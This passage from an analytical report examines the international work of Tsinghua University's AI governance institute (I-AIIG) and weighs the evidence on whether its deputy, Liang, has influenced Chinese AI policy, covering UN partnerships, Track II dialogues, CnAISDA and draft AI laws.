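Meetings with foreign bodies are usually shorter and more formal. Liang's meeting with Globethics in Beijing in March 2024 came about through Gong Ke, an academic member of I-AIIG. According to I-AIIG, the foundation's president, Christoph Stueckelberger, was interested in using AI in higher education and in developing courses on AI governance. Two years later, Globethics was one of many partners in an event the institute co-hosted in Geneva. The Beijing meeting might have helped bring this about, but Globethics works on AI ethics and would have had its own reasons to join.

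Embassy staff and official delegations also visit the institute. I-AIIG reports that South Korea's minister for economic affairs in Beijing, Kim Jin-dong, visited on 11 August 2026 with two colleagues from the embassy. Its news pages also carry headlines about a vice-president of the European Commission, a delegation from the British foreign ministry and two groups from Brazil. These visits show that foreign governments are interested in I-AIIG, but they should count towards Liang's record only where a notice records that he attended.

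### Work with the United Nations

Liang's most concrete international job is coordinating the UN University hub with Jaimee Stuart, acting head of research at the UN University's institute in Macau. The hub followed two years of growing ties between I-AIIG and the UN University. I-AIIG was a founding member of the university's AI network in April 2024, and by July 2025 they had signed a memorandum that the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, described as the foundation for a UN AI centre. Marwala and Yang Bin, a senior Tsinghua official, signed the agreement that set up the hub.

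According to *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub*, the hub will study how to monitor AI risks and evaluate AI ethically, publish in a joint book series, and train policymakers, with a particular focus on poorer countries. It also plans to offer a dual master's degree and internships at the UN University. By July 2026 the hub was a co-organiser of the WAIC forum.

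The coordinator role is better evidence of responsibility than an appearance on a panel, because a coordinator has to get things done. But the launch notice describes only what the hub will do, with no budget, staff numbers or deadlines. The master's degree would be a good test of whether those plans are carried out, because two universities have to agree on admissions, teaching and who awards what, and it is easy to check whether a programme has enrolled students.

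Xue has represented the institute at the UN's own meetings. The UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026, and I-AIIG co-hosted an official side event that day with the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank. Xue argued there for "safe zones" in which scientists from rival countries could work together on AI safety, and objected to excluding researchers because of their nationality. Liang is not among the nine speakers listed in I-AIIG (2026), although the hub he coordinates was a partner.

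UNESCO and Uzbekistan award the Beruniy Prize for research on the ethics of AI. According to Tsinghua University, UNESCO's director-general presented it in Samarkand on 6 November 2025, and Xue accepted the medal for the institute while Liang and Xiao attended as invitees.

Sources differ slightly on who won the Beruniy Prize. The Government of Uzbekistan's *The laureates of the UNESCO–Uzbekistan Beruniy International Prize were announced in Samarkand* (2025) lists Xue, Liang and Xiao among the laureates, while Tsinghua names the institute. Xue's acceptance speech supports Tsinghua's version. In the text published by I-AIIG (2025), he accepts on the institute's behalf, thanks UNESCO for recognising "our collective efforts" and introduces Liang and Xiao as colleagues. It is safest to say that the institute won and that the Uzbek government listed the institute's three leaders. Calling it a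 prize for Liang's own research would be an overstatement.

As two of the prize's first laureates, Liang and the Brazilian professor Virgílio Almeida led lectures and discussions on AI ethics on 5 August 2026 for more than 300 competitors from around the world. This kind of international teaching is close to what the UN University hub is supposed to do.

### Track II dialogues

None of this is Track II diplomacy in the usual sense, because a Track II dialogue depends on privacy. David Edelman, an American participant in the talks between CISS and the Brookings Institution, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such a dialogue leaves governments with "total deniability". I-AIIG streams its forums to public audiences that have reached half a million, and publishes notices about them afterwards.

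Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American military commander, started the CISS–Brookings dialogue. Xiao and Zhu report in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that a working group agreed on the meaning of 25 terms but that the two sides still differed over where intelligence ends and autonomy begins. This disagreement matters because governments can hardly limit autonomous weapons without agreeing on what makes a weapon autonomous.

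According to CISS (2024), more than 30 people attended the tenth round, held in Bali in June 2024. They included Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, and Michael Sellitto of the American AI company Anthropic. Participants discussed terminology, AI companies and the official talks between the two governments, and worked through a simulated crisis involving AI. Xiao gave one of the keynotes. She was also the Chinese counterpart who appeared on stage with Edelman at a UN conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026.

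CISS does not name Liang in its account of the Bali round, and no record found places him in any of the other 13 rounds or in two other sets of talks. Xiao moderated a session at a dialogue between CISS and the Carnegie Endowment in April 2025, but CISS (2025) does not mention Liang. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), which co-hosts the World Peace Forum, runs a separate China–US dialogue on AI. Xue was a delegate at the dialogue's third meeting, in February 2025. The Liang named in CPIFA's notice of that meeting (2025) is Liang Zhixiang, a senior vice president of Baidu.

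Other people connected to the institute also take part in such talks. Gong Ke was in the Chinese delegation to a dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), the two delegations asked their governments to set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control, with leading AI companies and safety experts. Public roundtables rarely produce such a specific request to people who could act on it.

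Liang moderated the 2025 WAIC forum where Craig Mundie and Cui Tiankai, who had both taken part in the private CPIFA dialogue, appeared together in public. Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, co-chaired the American side of the dialogue, and Cui, a former ambassador, was in the Chinese delegation. Xue, who also took part in the private talks, moderated their conversation at the forum rather than Liang.

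Liang could have attended a closed meeting without being publicly named. CISS named only about a dozen of the more than 30 people in Bali. But organisers tend to name speakers and session chairs, so if he went to that round, he probably did not have a leading role.

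## Has the institute's work, or Liang's, influenced Chinese AI policy?

The institute has probably had some influence, mostly through its dean, Xue Lan, and mostly on how China takes part in international talks about AI. No public evidence shows that a Chinese law, plan or standard changed because of something Liang wrote or said. He may have had little influence or exerted it in private, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

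### What would count as evidence

Advice to a government can leave several kinds of trace, some more telling than others:

- A seat on a body that drafts rules or advises ministries shows that a scholar could reach people with power. It doesn't show that they listened.
- A proposal that later appears in an official text is better evidence, provided the scholar made it first and few other people were making it.
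- A citation by an official, explaining where a policy came from, would be better still. Chinese regulations rarely name the scholars behind them, so this kind of evidence is scarce for everyone.
- Testimony from people who took part can show who persuaded whom, although participants tend to remember their own side as having mattered.

Chairing a forum or writing for a state newspaper passes none of these tests.

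### CnAISDA and the Carnegie study

The best independent evidence about the institute concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that appeared in February 2025. Its leaders call it China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, which Britain, the United States and other countries set up to study and reduce the risks of AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, traces the association's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents.

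They describe Tsinghua as the association's "clear intellectual and organizational nucleus". The association lists an address and phone number at the university. I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted the association's launch at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit.

The study also connects the institute's leaders to the work of creating the network before its launch. After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, a small group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference supported the idea. The next month, the party leadership set a goal of building a system to supervise AI safety, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be bidding to become the national institute. Forming a network meant that the government did not have to choose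 between them. Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build it: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi. The first three have held positions at I-AIIG.

This is good evidence that people at the top of the institute helped create a body that speaks for China abroad, but weaker evidence of any effect on rules inside China. As of June 2025, CnAISDA did not test AI models and seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its name changes with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. According to the study, the government probably backed the association mainly to get a place in global discussions, and it was still unclear whether the association could change domestic policy.

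Singer and colleagues see one hopeful sign that CnAISDA may be influencing China's leaders. In February 2025, CnAISDA shared a document in Paris that called for early warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Two months later the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response".

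The timing is consistent with influence, but the wording was not new. In August 2023 a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, published a model AI law. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), which includes the Chinese original, the draft would have made a national AI regulator responsible for setting up risk monitoring and warning, along with an emergency response system for AI incidents. The Politburo's staff could have found the language there or in China's rules for other kinds of emergency. The Tsinghua group may still have influenced the leaders by helping persuade them that the subject deserved their time, but matching phrases can't prove that.

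### How advice could travel through Xue

Xue clearly holds a formal policy role, since he advises the State Council and, according to his Tsinghua University biography, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which advises the science ministry. The committee's 2021 *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Xue therefore led the body that published an official text on AI, which is stronger evidence of influence than anything available for Liang.

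The norms may also have influenced China's first nationwide rules on AI ethics review, which took effect in March 2026. Earlier ethics guidelines had no means of enforcement, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The new rules require organisations to set up internal ethics committees, and outside experts may have to review riskier work, including highly autonomous AI in places where a failure could endanger people. Officials who wanted binding rules on human control could plausibly have started from the norms that Xue's committee had already written. But the industry ministry helped issue the 2026 rules, and the guide does not identify who supplied the ideas.

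It is harder to say how much of this belongs to the institute, because Xue holds the posts personally and also runs two other Tsinghua bodies. An official who asks for Xue's opinion isn't necessarily asking for I-AIIG's. But as the institute's dean, Xue probably draws on the work of its AI governance researchers. Singer and colleagues note that I-AIIG has made recommendations on domestic AI governance, but they do not identify one that the government adopted.

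Xue's public arguments show why it is difficult to trace an idea to its source. In a speech translated in *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (Xue, 2026), he lists the institutions that China needs before it can use AI widely, including rules on liability, audits, certification and regulatory sandboxes. I-AIIG had recommended sandboxes in its review of 2025, so the dean and the institute agree on them. But the Academy of Social Sciences had included an article on sandboxes in its model law two years before that review. If the government builds a national sandbox, at least two groups could claim credit for the idea.

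### Liang and the AI law

The body of the Carnegie study never mentions Liang, so he was probably not one of the main people behind CnAISDA, though a study like this would not name every deputy who wrote a memo or arranged a meeting. His title alone is not enough reason to credit him with part of what Xue, Yao and Fu did.

His influence might also show up in China's proposed AI law. The State Council announced in May 2023 that it would work towards such a law, according to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. It then planned to send a draft to the legislature in 2024, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). As of mid-2026, China had neither a comprehensive AI law nor a published official draft, although the legislature had included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, according to The Legal 500.

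Regulators have continued without it, writing separate rules as new problems appear. These cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and video, generative AI, labelling and, since July 2026, AI companions. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law also requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision, but it does not set detailed duties for companies.

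MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (April 2026) reported on an article by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission. Wang based the article on a 2024 speech, apparently the same one that Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, described as the clearest account so far of the principles behind the law. An official in Wang's position could settle part of the question by saying which scholars the drafters relied on, but no known statement by Wang or any other official credits Liang or I-AIIG.

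Without an official draft, the nearest substitutes are the versions that scholars have written, which have no legal force:

| Scholars' draft | Who wrote it | Liang's part |
|---|---|---|
| Model law 1.0, August 2023 | A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | None known |
| Draft for suggestions, March 2024 | Seven named experts, none from Tsinghua | Not a drafter |
| Model law 2.0, April 2024 | Experts from 20 academies and universities, and one company | None known |

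The March 2024 draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is the only one of the three with a known list of drafters. They were six university academics, mostly from institutions that specialise in law, and an engineer from a government research academy. Liang was not among them, so he can't claim credit for this text. His absence is weak evidence about his standing, because he is an economist by training and the team had to write clauses on liability and copyright.

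Liang could have had a part in the revised model law, as Tsinghua may have been one of the twenty institutions involved. The model law's authors included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

Liang has made no known public statement on the proposed law either. His remark to CGTN about red lines could be an argument for a comprehensive law or for detailed rules for each industry, since both would tell companies where the lines are.

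Zhang Linghan, one of the seven drafters, defends a "small, fast and targeted approach" as a stage on the way to a fuller law in *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026). Liang's preference for scenario-based rules is similar, but Zhang has also helped write a complete draft. When the legislature publishes its own draft, anyone will be able to compare the two and look for unusual clauses that appear in both. Liang's known work on AI consists of books, articles and interviews, and traces of those will be much harder to find in a statute.

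### Committees and standards bodies

Liang's known seats on state expert groups date from before I-AIIG existed, and his I-AIIG biography does not list any committee on AI. The biography is undated and may be out of date, so the omission doesn't prove that he has no such seat. But membership of the national AI governance committee would be a considerable honour and relevant to the institute's work, so the institute would have good reason to mention it.

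Standards bodies matter because Chinese regulators often turn broad duties into technical tests. TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, published an AI safety framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The framework is not binding, but The Legal 500 says it has influenced later regulations. A scholar who helped write it could have had more effect on policy than one who gave many interviews.

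Liang's earlier research on patents and standards would suit work on AI standards. In December 2024 the industry ministry set up a 41-member committee to develop these standards, covering large language models, model evaluation and risk management. TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) highlights members from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and says that academics also belong. Liang has no confirmed seat on this committee or on TC260.

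### Who said it first?

The remaining test compares the dates of Liang's arguments with those of official texts. His article on "AI Plus", the government's drive to spread AI through the economy, came after the main policy. The State Council issued that policy on 21 August 2025, with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035, according to *"AI+" Initiative* by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. Liang (2025) explained the policy in a CGTN opinion article two months later, on 27 October.

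The institute has a slightly better claim, but its partners more likely chose a book title to match a government campaign than gave the campaign its name. The institute launched its first books on AI in particular industries in July 2025, a month before the policy, and one had "Artificial Intelligence plus" in its title. But a policy of that size takes much longer than a month to prepare. The State Council also called its document an opinion on "deepening the implementation" of the initiative, so the government had started the initiative before August.

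Liang's other comments in state media also came after the policies they discussed. In September 2025 China Daily published an interview with him about the premier's plan for international AI cooperation, three days after its announcement. The following week he praised China's Global Governance Initiative, which was also existing policy, on a CGTN programme. These appearances show that state editors trust him to explain official policy to foreigners. If anything, they are evidence that the government influences what he talks about.

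In his *China Daily* article of February 2025, Liang made a proposal of his own, for an open dialogue on AI within the UN. Days later, CnAISDA's document in Paris also put the UN at the centre. But Singer and colleagues describe the UN as the Chinese government's traditionally preferred venue for these discussions, so Liang was recommending what his government already wanted.

The most promising case for influence is the balance between development and safety. Liang and Zhang Hui published their article on "balanced and inclusive" AI governance in 2022. Officials later moved in Liang's direction. An earlier draft of the government's rules on generative AI was stricter, but the version issued in July 2023 gave equal weight to development and safety.

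Even so, Singer and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the party wanted economic growth after its Covid-19 lockdowns. AI companies also had an interest in looser rules. "Balance" is such a common word in Chinese policy that its appearance in both places is weak evidence of influence. Stronger evidence would be a specific measure that Liang proposed and regulators then adopted, such as an unusual threshold, an exemption or a new kind of permit, but no such case is known.

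### The case for hidden influence

Liang could still have a large effect on policy that the public record barely shows, because many policy briefs are never published. As Xue's deputy and co-author, Liang is well placed to write them. If Xue needed a paper for the State Council on how to regulate AI in cars or banks, Liang would be a natural person to ask.

The reply is right that silence proves nothing, but it doesn't show that Liang had influence. It would apply equally well to dozens of other well-connected professors, and it would sound just as reasonable if officials had filed his briefs and forgotten them.

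Chinese institutions can keep a brief secret and still say publicly how well officials received it. Tsinghua's older science policy institute, where Liang is deputy director, does this, and he may have contributed to some of the advice it says leaders commended. No similar claim about his own work on AI has appeared, though he would have good professional reasons to publicise one. Its absence is therefore slight evidence against his influence on AI policy, even if his briefs are secret.

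Given his position and past work, Liang seems likely to have contributed to advice on AI that officials have read. He seems much less likely to have been the decisive influence on any particular policy, because that would probably have left at least one trace in a committee list, an official's speech or the recollections of the people Carnegie interviewed.
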